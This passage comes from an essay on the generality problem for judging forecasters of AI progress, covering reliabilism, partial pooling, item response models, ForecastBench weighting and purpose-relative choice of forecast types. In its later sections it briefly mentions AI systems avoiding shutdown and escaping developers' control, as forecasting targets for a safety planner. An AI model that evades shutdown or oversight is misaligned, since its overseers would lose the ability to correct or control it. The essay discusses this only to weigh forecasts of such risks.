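
Lyons's *Algorithm and Parameters* (2019) takes nearly the opposite approach and accepts types that ordinary people would never think of. Lyons defines an algorithm as a detailed procedure for getting from inputs to outputs, and a parameter as a psychological variable that systematically affects how the mind carries out the algorithm. The relevant type is the complete algorithm plus the values of all the parameters that made a causal difference.

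"Extending a line" is far too vague for this. Tom's algorithm would specify how he chooses the scores, draws the line and turns the gap between 80% and 75% into a probability. Its parameters might include how closely he was paying attention and how strongly recent scores influence him. Beth's algorithm would specify how she searches for older benchmarks and counts the successes, and one parameter might be how similar a case has to look before she includes it.

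This has an advantage over Beebe's rule, because a company's secret model isn't part of Tom's psychology and so can't affect his type. But like Alston's view, it doesn't settle the domain. If Tom concentrates harder on questions about AI, the subject affects a parameter, and his AI forecasts belong to a separate type. If he handles every series of numbers in exactly the same way, his forecasts about AI and wheat share a type, even if one set is much more accurate than the other.

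AI forecasters come closest to meeting Lyons's requirements, since an operator can keep the model and its settings fixed. But the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that a fixed model may still forecast some subjects better than others, so an exact description of the method may not tell a reader how much to trust the next forecast.

Some philosophers think that reliabilists don't need a rule. *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem* (2017) defends replies that deflect the objection without offering a theory of the relevant type. A philosopher who wants to keep reliabilism may be content with this, but the reader still has to decide which of Tom's and Beth's past forecasts to look at.

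### Bishop and Conee on judging the evidence

Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that we would still face the problem if no rule worked well and we judged forecasters by their evidence and arguments instead of their reliability. His reason is that any plausible theory must allow that people are sometimes justified by knowing that their method is reliable.

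One of his examples is a doctor, Sandra, who has to decide whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a simple decision tree that asks about blood pressure, age and one type of abnormal heart rhythm. She knows studies have found the tree more reliable than doctors' own judgment. In another example, you know someone is highly reliable about US history, and you believe her when she says Lincoln was the 16th president.

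Both beliefs are clearly justified, and in both cases the reason seems to be a success rate. But if the historian happens to be the person standing nearest to you, the belief about Lincoln also belongs to the type "believing whoever is nearest about US history", which is unreliable. Bishop says that any theory that mentions the historian's record, reliabilist or not, has to explain why that record is the relevant one. A reader who believes Tom because of his benchmark record has to explain the same thing about that record.

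Bishop argues against treating the method a person deliberately chose as the relevant one. In Bishop's example, Paula spends the afternoon doing thousands of simple sums, then spends the last five minutes before five o'clock forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends those beliefs by saying that she chose a highly reliable method, "forming beliefs between noon and five". Similarly, a forecaster could answer 200 questions about which heads of government will still be in office next week, add one forecast of human extinction, and defend that forecast by citing the accuracy of "my forecasts this month".

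Conee (2013) replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that Bishop's examples pose no such problem for some theories. One example is evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if it fits the person's evidence. Conee argues that evidentialism can explain Bishop's examples without anything like a relevant type.

Such an explanation could appeal to all of a person's evidence. Sandra's evidence includes the studies of the decision tree, which support her belief about the patient. Paula knows that her sums were right, but she also knows that she spent the last five minutes daydreaming, and taken together, this evidence doesn't support her optimism. An evidentialist can consider every type that a person knows about and doesn't have to say that one of them alone settles the matter.

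This makes evidentialism a natural theory for a reader who can follow the arguments. She can ask Tom why scores on the benchmark should keep rising at the same speed, and ask Beth whether her 20 older benchmarks are really similar to this one. She doesn't need a success rate for either of them. She still has to decide which past benchmarks are comparable. This is the reference class problem, but it concerns the event, not the forecaster.

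Evidentialism helps less when a reader can't follow the arguments. Her main evidence is the forecasters' records, and she has to judge how strongly they support each forecast. Suppose Tom predicts how many programmers companies will employ next year, and she knows that people who use his method are right 90% of the time about AI benchmarks and 65% of the time about AI revenue. She can refuse to call either class of forecast "the relevant type", but she still has to decide how far to trust him, and that depends on whether she thinks hiring is more like benchmarks or revenue.

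## Can statistics find the right type?

A reader deciding how far to trust Tom on hiring can use both his benchmark record and his revenue record, giving each the weight that best predicts his accuracy on the hiring question. On this proposal, his scores on every type of question count as evidence, so the reader needs only a set of weights and doesn't have to pick out a single relevant type.

Weighting is necessary because a narrow record contains few questions, while a broad one includes many that are less relevant. The invented forecasters A and B answered 40 questions about technology, only four of them about AI revenue. If luck gives the score on a single question a standard deviation of 0.25 (again a guess), an average over those four has a standard error of 0.125, so A's true average on revenue could easily be 0.10 or 0.30 rather than the observed 0.20. Over all 40 questions the standard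 error is only 0.04, but most of them had nothing to do with AI.

### Mixing a narrow record with a broad one

Statisticians call the usual compromise partial pooling:

$$\text{estimate}=w\times\text{narrow average}+(1-w)\times\text{broad average},\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of resolved questions in the narrow record, and $r=\sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that luck adds to the score on one question. The term $\tau^2$ measures how much a person's skill truly varies across types, meaning how far her long-run average on a narrow type tends to lie from her overall long-run average.

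The formula for $w$ comes from minimizing the expected squared error. Luck gives the narrow average an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. The broad average, if it covers enough questions for luck to cancel out, still has an expected squared error of $\tau^2$, because the person may be better or worse on this type than in general. The error of the mixture is therefore

$$w^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(1-w)^2\tau^2$$

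which is smallest when $w=n/(n+r)$.

Suppose $r=12$, roughly the value for $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.072$. Four AI questions then give $w=4/16=0.25$, so three-quarters of the estimate comes from the broad record. With 36 AI questions, $w=36/48=0.75$. The weight shifts gradually, so nobody has to decide when the narrow record is long enough to use.

The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. If errors on the four AI questions from the 2022 tournament correlated at 0.5, those questions gave only about as much information as 1.6 unrelated ones, which lowers $w$ from 0.25 to 0.12.

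If no questions of the narrow type have resolved, $w=0$ and the estimate is the broad average, with a typical error of $\tau$. If someone's broad average is 0.20 and $\tau$ is 0.072, her true average on the new type could well be anything from 0.06, which is excellent, to 0.34, which is worse than answering 50% every time. If $\tau$ is only 0.02, the range is 0.16 to 0.24, and a reader could rely on her without any record on the new type. The smaller $\tau$ would also raise $r$ to about 156, and the weight of four narrow questions would fall from a quarter to a fortieth.

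Nobody seems to have measured $\tau$ for people who forecast AI, which would take the same kind of data as measuring transfer. The nearest evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political experts. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists his correlations. Experts' calibration, or how well their probabilities matched the frequency of events, correlated at 0.39 between questions inside and outside their specialty, and at 0.53 between short-term and long-term questions. Perhaps a change of subject reorders forecasters more than a change of horizon does. But luck also lowers such correlations, and we can't tell by how much without knowing how well experts' scores on half the questions in their specialty predicted their scores on the other half.

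### Which broad record?

The formula also needs a broad type to combine with the narrow one. Here are the estimates for A and B on AI revenue, with $w=0.25$ and two choices of broad type.

| Broad record | A | B | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technology (40 questions) | 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.215 ≈ 0.25 | A |
| All AI (10 questions) | 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.31 | 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.20 ≈ 0.24 | B |

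(These are poor predictions of the actual Brier scores, since some types are harder than others. But A and B answered the same questions, so the comparison between them is fair.)

The original difficulty returns, because we should ask A if we treat AI revenue as a branch of technology and B if we treat it as a branch of AI. A statistician would probably use both levels, first pulling each forecaster's AI average towards their technology average and then pulling their revenue average towards the adjusted AI average. With $r=12$ at both levels, A gets 0.251 and B gets 0.244. That is practically a tie, which seems sensible given such a short record. The order also depends on $r$ being 12 at both levels, and a small change could put A ahead.

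More data would settle the matter. If A and B kept their averages over 36 revenue questions, A would come out ahead with either broad type.

### What past scores predict

The best studies of how well a record predicts later accuracy are about geopolitics. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* covers two seasons of a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. In 2018, 326 volunteers forecast 188 questions, such as who would win Mexico's presidential election. In 2019, 547 paid workers forecast 398 questions. Participants took tests of reasoning and political knowledge beforehand.

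The tests were useful at the start, when nobody had a record. Once about 20 questions had resolved, past performance was the better guide in both seasons. Among the volunteers, though, the most informative part of the record was at first how many forecasts someone had made, including revisions. Their past accuracy became the best predictor only after about 40 questions had resolved. (These figures count the questions that had resolved in the tournament, and the average volunteer answered only 14 questions in the whole season.)

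Even a fairly long record left much of the variation in later scores unexplained. The researchers split the 2019 questions into an earlier and a later half, and forecasters' average scores on the two halves correlated at 0.54. This gives a rough idea of how noisy the scores are. The expected correlation between two records of $n$ questions each is $n/(n+k)$, where $k$ is the variance due to luck on one question divided by the true variance between people. The paid workers answered about 55 questions each, or 27 per half, so $k$ is about 23. It resembles $r$, except that it compares luck with the differences between people rather than between one person's skills.

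Atanasov and Himmelstein compared more predictors, using 515 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project. They split each person's questions into two random halves and checked what predicted accuracy on the second half. The table shows the absolute values of some of the correlations.

| What we know about the forecaster | Correlation with accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|
| Brier scores, relative to other people's on the same questions | 0.74 |
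| How close the forecasts were to the crowd's | 0.60 |
| How small the revisions were | 0.45 |
| How frequent the revisions were | 0.32 |
| Tests of reasoning | 0.27 |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Own rating of their expertise | 0.00 |

Past scores predicted accuracy best, and people's opinions of their own expertise did not predict it. But this test used random halves of the same tournament, which are about as similar as two sets of questions can be. When researchers compared forecasters' ranks in one season with their ranks in the next, the correlations were lower, at 0.37 and 0.44. The drop may come partly from using ranks instead of scores and partly from the new questions, even though they were still about geopolitics.

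A reader can measure how close a forecaster is to the crowd long before the answer is known, which is useful for questions about 2050. But closeness indicates skill only if the crowd is roughly right. In the 2022 tournament, both groups expected too little progress on AI benchmarks, so a forecaster who agreed with everyone else would have looked skilled by this measure and then done badly.

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* leaves open whether its results extend beyond geopolitics. It suggests that past scores might predict even better in fields that forecasters know well. This is plausible, but it concerns predicting scores from earlier scores in the same field, so it wouldn't help a reader who has only someone's geopolitical record and a question about AI.

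### Separating skill from difficulty

Scores have to be comparable before anyone can combine them. D was better than C on both AI and other technology but looked worse overall because D had answered more of the hard questions. Item response models, which psychologists developed for educational tests, address this problem by estimating each question's difficulty and each person's skill at the same time.

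Edgar Merkle and colleagues adapted such a model to forecasting in 2016. In the version that *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* uses, the accuracy of person $i$ on question $j$ is

$$a_{ij}=b_{0j}+(b_{1j}-b_{0j})e^{-b_2t_{ij}}+\lambda_j\theta_i+e_{ij}$$

Accuracy here is a rescaled Brier score on which higher is better. The terms with $b$ give the expected accuracy of an average forecaster with time $t$ left before the question resolves. This rises from $b_{0j}$ long before the deadline to $b_{1j}$ at the end, so people get less credit for waiting until the answer is nearly obvious. The person's skill is $\theta_i$, in standard deviations from the average. The parameter $\lambda_j$ measures how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled forecasters, and $e_{ij}$ is luck.

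Suppose two people each have an accuracy of 0.5, on different questions that both have $\lambda=0.5$. An average forecaster would have scored 1.0 on the first person's question and 0 on the second's. Ignoring luck, the first person's skill is (0.5 − 1.0)/0.5 = −1, well below average, and the second's is (0.5 − 0)/0.5 = +1, well above average, even though their raw accuracy is the same.

The model also weights the questions. If good and bad forecasters do equally well on a question, its $\lambda$ is close to zero, so the question has almost no effect on anyone's estimated skill.

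This is a problem for judging AI forecasters, because the model gives each person a single $\theta$. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, use a related model for test scores and call the assumption of a single proficiency "surely incorrect". They keep it because they want one number for predicting forecasting accuracy, and because estimates of several skills would be noisier.

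In a tournament with 90 questions about geopolitics and ten about AI, where skill at one is unrelated to skill at the other, the estimated $\theta$ will mostly reflect geopolitics. The AI questions will seem unrelated to skill and get a $\lambda$ near zero, so a reader interested in AI gets a skill score that the AI questions barely affect. A model with two skills would avoid this. With enough data, a statistician could even identify the types from the scores by looking for groups of questions on which the same people do well, but ten AI questions are too few for that.

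The evidence is mixed on whether item response models predict forecasters' performance better than simpler methods. In the 2018 season, researchers used past performance, test results and background to predict performance on the remaining questions. This explained 57% of the lasting differences between forecasters when they measured past accuracy with the item response model, and 34% when they used simple averages. But a simpler model that also adjusted for difficulty and timing predicted new scores about as well, and ran in seconds instead of an hour or more. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, item response scores were very stable but predicted accuracy only weakly. Scores from one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.89 with scores from the other half, but only 0.22 with accuracy on that other half.

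### The weights in ForecastBench

An overall ranking also depends on a choice of weights, whether or not anyone fits them to data. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on dataset questions and market questions. An automated system generates the dataset questions from databases of variables such as interest rates, share prices and temperatures. The market questions come from public forecasting sites and include more one-off events.

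The overall score is the plain average of the two category scores. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark, Dominus (2026) points out that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions therefore count as much as their 521 dataset questions. Each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, argues that the ranking is a poor guide for its clients. According to its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, AI has a built-in advantage on dataset questions, which have plenty of history and quick feedback. Some market questions are closer to what clients ask, such as how a new geopolitical crisis will develop. This implies that market questions should get more than half the weight, at least for those clients. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument can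 still be judged on its merits.

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. On the Brier Index, which ForecastBench also uses, an AI system scores 62 on dataset questions and 74 on market questions. A human group scores 60 and 78.

| Weighting | AI system | Human group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each category | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| Equal weight for each question (521 and 57) | 63.2 | 61.8 |
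| 90% on market questions | 72.8 | 76.2 |

The AI system wins if dataset questions get more than two-thirds of the weight. Weighting the categories equally produces a different winner from weighting the questions equally, though either choice may look neutral.

In the April 2026 ranking, the superforecasters led in both categories, so no choice of weights could have put an AI system ahead of them. The dispute mattered more for new AI models, which the benchmark at first ranked on dataset questions alone. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in that dataset ranking in March, but only one did by mid-April.

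Since then the superforecasters have lost their lead even on market questions, the category that Good Judgment prefers. In April they led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, according to Dominus, an AI system called Cassi was ahead by 76.6 to 75.6. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claimed only parity. Cassi was also the best of hundreds of entries, and a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had already warned that, with enough attempts, some system would pass the human score by luck.

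Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in 2024, while AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The benchmark tries to correct for this by adjusting scores for difficulty. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, it uses the market's own Brier score as the difficulty of a market question and estimates the difficulty of dataset questions with a statistical model. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had gained or lost from their mix of easy and hard market questions, and found almost no effect. That check covers only the mix, so it can't show how they would have done on the questions of 2026.

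A score on market questions depends partly on whether the forecaster saw the market's price. Forecasters usually see it before they answer, and Dominus calculates that simply submitting the price would score 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that. When the benchmark's operators ran their own models on the same questions, the median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than guessing. A client whose question no market covers would therefore learn little from the 68.1. Changing the weight of market questions wouldn't help, because forecasters usually answer them with a price that wouldn't exist for the client's question.

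### What the weights assume

Partial pooling has several advantages as an answer to the generality problem. A type with only one resolved question gets a weight of 1/13 if $r=12$, so a single lucky guess can't make anyone look perfectly reliable. Forecasts within a very broad type can still get different grades, because narrower records change the estimate as they grow. Beebe's statistical rule splits a type over any difference in reliability, however small, but partial pooling gives small differences little weight. A judge can also fix the weights before the next result comes in, which Conee and Feldman's racing expert never does.

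But the weight $w$ depends on how many questions have resolved, which is a fact about the reader's evidence, not about the forecaster. Tom's method doesn't become more or less reliable when she looks up four more of his scores. With unlimited data, $w$ would approach 1 for every type on which his skill really differs, and she would always use the narrowest type available. The broad record helps her only because she has too few scores for the narrow type. She can therefore use partial pooling to estimate a success rate from limited data, but not to decide which type's success rate to estimate. A reliabilist who chooses the narrowest type faces the single-case problem again.

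A reader who wants a good prediction and not a theory of justification may not care about this, but she still has to make an assumption of her own. When she uses $\tau$ to judge how far a broad record might mislead her about AI hiring, she assumes that hiring differs from the types she has data on by about as much as those types differ from each other. Statisticians call this kind of assumption exchangeability. It is the generality problem in another form, because she has to decide which collection of types hiring belongs to, and $\tau$ may be smaller for "questions about AI companies" than for "questions about the future".

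This assumption can be partly tested, unlike a philosopher's choice of the relevant type. Suppose a tournament covered 20 types with plenty of questions in each. A statistician could hide everyone's scores on one type, predict them from the other 19, and repeat this for each type. If the errors were usually small, a reader would have good reason to trust a similar prediction of scores on hiring questions, where forecasters also have to judge how companies will behave over a year or two.

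She would have much less reason to trust it about human extinction by 2100, because all 20 types would consist of short-run questions. Even if the test showed that skill carries over from oil prices to benchmarks and from benchmarks to hiring, it wouldn't measure how much of that skill remains in forecasts 75 years ahead.

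## May the right type depend on who is asking, and why?

A reader has to decide which of a forecaster's success rates she wants before she can estimate it. Contextualists about the relevant type say this choice depends on her purpose. On their view, an investor and a government official can judge the same forecaster by different types and both be right.

### "Reliable" and "tall"

A woman of 1.80 metres is tall for a schoolteacher and short for a professional basketball centre. When someone calls her tall, listeners can usually tell which comparison is meant without a rule. In *The Simple Solution to the Problem of Generality* (1995), Mark Heller proposed that "reliable" works similarly. One of his examples, which *Reliabilism and Relativism* (2015) retells, is a car that almost always starts when he turns the key. This morning's start belongs to many types, including starts in the morning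 and starts in normal conditions, but people can tell reliable cars from unreliable ones without deciding which type matters. Heller therefore thinks it unreasonable to demand that reliabilists give a general principle for choosing the type.

Context can affect what "reliable" means in two ways. It can set how high a success rate has to be, as when a surgeon demands more of her instruments than a cook does, and it can set which success rate counts. Conee and Feldman accept that context can set the required rate but point out that this doesn't help with the generality problem, so contextualists need context to determine which rate counts.

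Baumann (2005), in *Varieties of Contextualism*, illustrates the second kind with Jack, the only witness in a summer trial. Jack has a five-minute blackout on Wednesday morning while the court is questioning him, but his answers happen to be correct. He is reliable over the week of the trial but not over those five minutes. He is also unreliable over the whole year, because he drinks heavily in the cold months. A prosecutor who wants to use Jack in later trials tends to judge him over a long period, while a defence lawyer who cares only about this session tends to judge him over a short one. Baumann considers both choices legitimate.

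Definitions of expertise give contextualism some support. Goldman defines experts by their ability to help other people, and Quast, in a 2016 paper also called *Expertise*, treats expertise as a service and contrasts the expert with a client. If experts exist to solve their clients' problems, it is natural to use the client's problem to define the domain in "expert in domain D".

*Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* rejects definitions of this kind, because a real expert may be bad at teaching, and someone who knows little may still help others with a few true beliefs. The teaching objection matters less for forecasters, since a client can use a probability without understanding where it came from. But a forecaster who was right about one company's revenue has helped the investor who asked, even if she was just lucky. We can therefore use the client's problem to decide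 where to look for skill, but one success in solving it doesn't prove that the skill exists.

### An investor, a regulator and a safety planner

Suppose an investor is deciding whether to buy shares in AI companies. The right type for her is forecasts of AI companies' revenue about a year ahead. Of the invented forecasters A and B, A has the better record on that type, although B did better on AI as a whole.

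Overall rankings of real forecasters won't help the investor much. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, Ajeya Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford, whom Epoch AI describes as a regular top forecaster, came 14th. But only one of the 11 questions concerned revenue, and Cotra did badly on it. The *AI 2027* scenario came much closer on OpenAI's revenue for the same year. Judged by the investor's type, its authors have a better claim to reliability than Cotra, even though Cotra finished ahead of two of them in the survey. Their claim is still weak, because the forecast covered only one company and came out four months after Cotra made hers.

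The investor also has to check that forecasters were answering her question. The survey asked for annualized revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, that is well above its revenue for the calendar year. Epoch AI found that, of 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualized revenue, two clearly meant the full year's revenue, and 22 gave explanations too vague to tell.

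A regulator writing rules for next year's models needs forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do within a year. On forecasts of this type, Cotra and the survey's respondents as a group count as fairly reliable, since they did reasonably well on most benchmarks. The superforecasters' poor results from 2022 bear less on the regulator's question, because those forecasts were for several years ahead.

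But the regulator may care mostly about dangerous abilities, and if she narrows the type to those, the respondents look worse. They underestimated both hacking scores and the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for help with biological and similar weapons. According to Epoch AI, many argued that models would struggle to devise novel threats. That seems to have been right, but under OpenAI's rule a model would also get a higher rating if it gave enough help to someone with only basic training, and respondents had not expected that.

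A regulator may also mind some errors more than others, since being unprepared for a dangerous model could do far more harm than preparing for one that never arrives. She would do better to choose questions that suit her purpose, score the answers with an ordinary rule such as the Brier score, and allow for the unequal harms when she writes the regulations. If she instead gave better scores to forecasters who tend to guess too high, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

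A safety planner, who decides how much to spend on containing AI systems, needs to know how likely people are to lose control of them. The planner's type should be forecasts about whether AI systems escape their developers' control and whether people regain it. The survey's closest question was about OpenAI's rating for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown. The median respondent correctly expected this rating to rise, but a model can have such an ability without anyone losing control of it.

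So nobody yet counts as reliable by the planner's type. The regulator's forecasters could help with part of the question by predicting when dangerous abilities will arrive. But the concerned and skeptical participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed mainly about what would happen after that, and the planner has no scored record to consult on it.

### Does a purpose settle the type?

Conee and Feldman agree that context sometimes settles the type. In their example, the owner of an old car says there are three ways to start it: rolling it downhill in gear, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. Only the first two usually work. If he then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which type he means. But most remarks don't come with such a list. When Jones says that Smith knows there is a maple nearby, he may not be thinking about how she formed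 her belief at all, but his claim is still plainly true.

The best reply is that the right type depends on what people need, regardless of what they have in mind. *Reliabilism and Relativism* defends this view with the example of a car crash at a congested roundabout. The best explanation for a jury deciding who was responsible is that the driver was impatient, while the best explanation for an official who wants to prevent further crashes is the traffic. The driver's impatience would be the best explanation for the jury even if nobody had told them about it, because which explanation is best depends on their task and the facts. Similarly, the investor needs someone who is reliable about revenue even if she has never heard of question types.

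This reply works less well for Jones, who doesn't seem to need anything. If someone asks out of idle curiosity whether Cotra is reliable about AI, perhaps the question has no answer until they say what the forecasts are for. That is much harder to say about Smith, whose belief about the maple is justified whether or not anyone has a use for it. Contextualism is therefore more convincing as advice about whom to trust than as a theory of justification.

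Conee and Feldman also object that the person judging a belief can be wrong about how it was formed. Jones sees Smith glimpse a bird in poor light and denies that Smith knows its species, but Smith recognized it by its song. An investor could dismiss a forecaster for extending a revenue curve when she had actually added up the companies' signed contracts. Contextualists can answer that a purpose selects only among the types that a forecast belongs to. The investor's purpose makes revenue the relevant subject, but it doesn't change how the forecaster worked.

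Even then, several types may suit one purpose. *Reliabilism and Relativism* accepts that there may be no formula that leads from a context to the best explanation. The investor could use forecasts about the revenue of AI companies or of young software companies in general. But given her purpose, the better type is the one in which a forecaster's accuracy better predicts its accuracy on the revenue she cares about. Which type that is is a question of fact, though she may not have the data to answer it.

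### Are they really disagreeing?

If the investor says A is reliable and the regulator says A isn't, contextualism implies that both may be right, which seems correct in their case. But the people who argued in 2026 about superforecasters thought they disagreed about whom to believe, and it would be odd to tell them they had only applied "reliable" to different types. Baumann complains that a rival version of contextualism seems to end the discussion before it starts, because each side can declare different things relevant, but his own version looks open to the same complaint.

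The best reply uses Baumann's other points that people often share practical interests and that institutions sometimes make rules because people would otherwise disagree. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer want different things from Jack, but both have to address the judge's question of whether a car was parked at the crime scene. People who argue about superforecasters also share a question if they all want to know how likely an AI catastrophe is. They then disagree about whether success on benchmarks or in geopolitics is the better guide to accuracy on that question, and at least one side can be wrong.

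Two people can check whether they really disagree about a forecaster if they list the questions they would each use her for and say how accurate they expect her to be on each one. If the investor and the regulator both expect A to forecast revenue well and benchmarks badly, they don't really disagree about her.

Some philosophers prefer a view on which people like the investor and the regulator really do disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a relativist view on which the truth of a claim about justification depends on the context of the person assessing it, who may not be the person who made it. If "reliable" worked like this, the regulator could correctly call the investor's claim false, and the investor could correctly say the same of the regulator's. But this doesn't help a third person decide whether to ask A.

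### Choosing the type after the results

If a purpose can determine the type, people can invent a purpose that suits the results. A forecaster with a poor record can pick out the questions she did well on and recommend herself to anyone who cares about those questions.

Suppose an unskilled forecaster's record can be cut into 20 independent classes, and luck gives her a 5% chance of looking impressive in each. The chance that she looks impressive in none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that she has at least one to show is therefore

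$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

Real classes overlap, so a forecaster who succeeds on "AI benchmarks" tends to succeed on "AI" too, which lowers the figure. But forecasters can choose from more than 20 classes. Christiano's forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad alone fitted 270 combinations of types.

Searching a record in this way destroys most of its value as evidence. Suppose one forecaster in ten is skilled, and a skilled forecaster has a 50% chance of looking impressive in any given class. If a reader picks one class in advance and the forecaster looks impressive in it, the probability that she is skilled rises from 10% to about 53%. If the forecaster picks her best class afterwards, the reader learns only that she looked impressive in at least one class. Almost all skilled forecasters do, but so do 64% of unskilled ones, so the probability rises only to about 15%.

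The obvious safeguard is to name the type before the questions resolve, as AI Digest did by fixing its survey questions in advance. Someone also has to decide beforehand how to treat a question that lapses. For example, OpenAI dropped its persuasion rating in April 2025, after the median respondent had given a 40% chance that it would rise. The median forecasts for OpenAI's four risk ratings would have had a Brier score of 0.28 if the persuasion rating had risen and 0.23 if it had stayed the same. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, so whether the group beat that baseline would have depended on the missing answer.

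Judges should also score every question in the type they have named. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* mentions that respondents to the 2025 survey could skip any question, and AI Futures Project says the same of the 2026 survey. A respondent could skip revenue because she felt unsure about it and still present her score as a record on AI. An organizer can fill each gap with the median forecast, so that skipping a question gives nobody an advantage over the typical respondent.

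Another safeguard is to report several types side by side. A report on Cotra would list her benchmark and revenue results separately, so the regulator and the investor could each find the one they needed. But if a reader scans 20 lines for the best one, an unskilled forecaster again has a 64% chance of meeting the standard on at least one by luck. The reader could cut that chance to about 5% by setting a stricter standard, one that an unskilled forecaster meets on any given line only 0.25% of the time. Skilled forecasters would then need longer records to meet it too.

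These precautions don't help if the type was wrong from the start. Suppose that in December 2024 the investor had decided to judge forecasters by their overall scores in the AI Digest survey, then waited a year and counted every answer. She would have ranked Cotra near the top, because almost none of the questions were about revenue.

A good type can also go out of date. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of believing the weather forecast, which is a more reliable process now than it was 20 years ago because forecasting has improved. Forecasters can get worse as well. If AI companies come to depend on a few huge contracts instead of millions of subscribers, the people who were good at forecasting their revenue may lose their advantage.

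The safety planner could make the most serious mistake of this kind. If the planner named "AI benchmarks" as the type today and scored every question for five years, the record would be honest and fairly long, but it would contain no forecasts about whether people lose control of AI.
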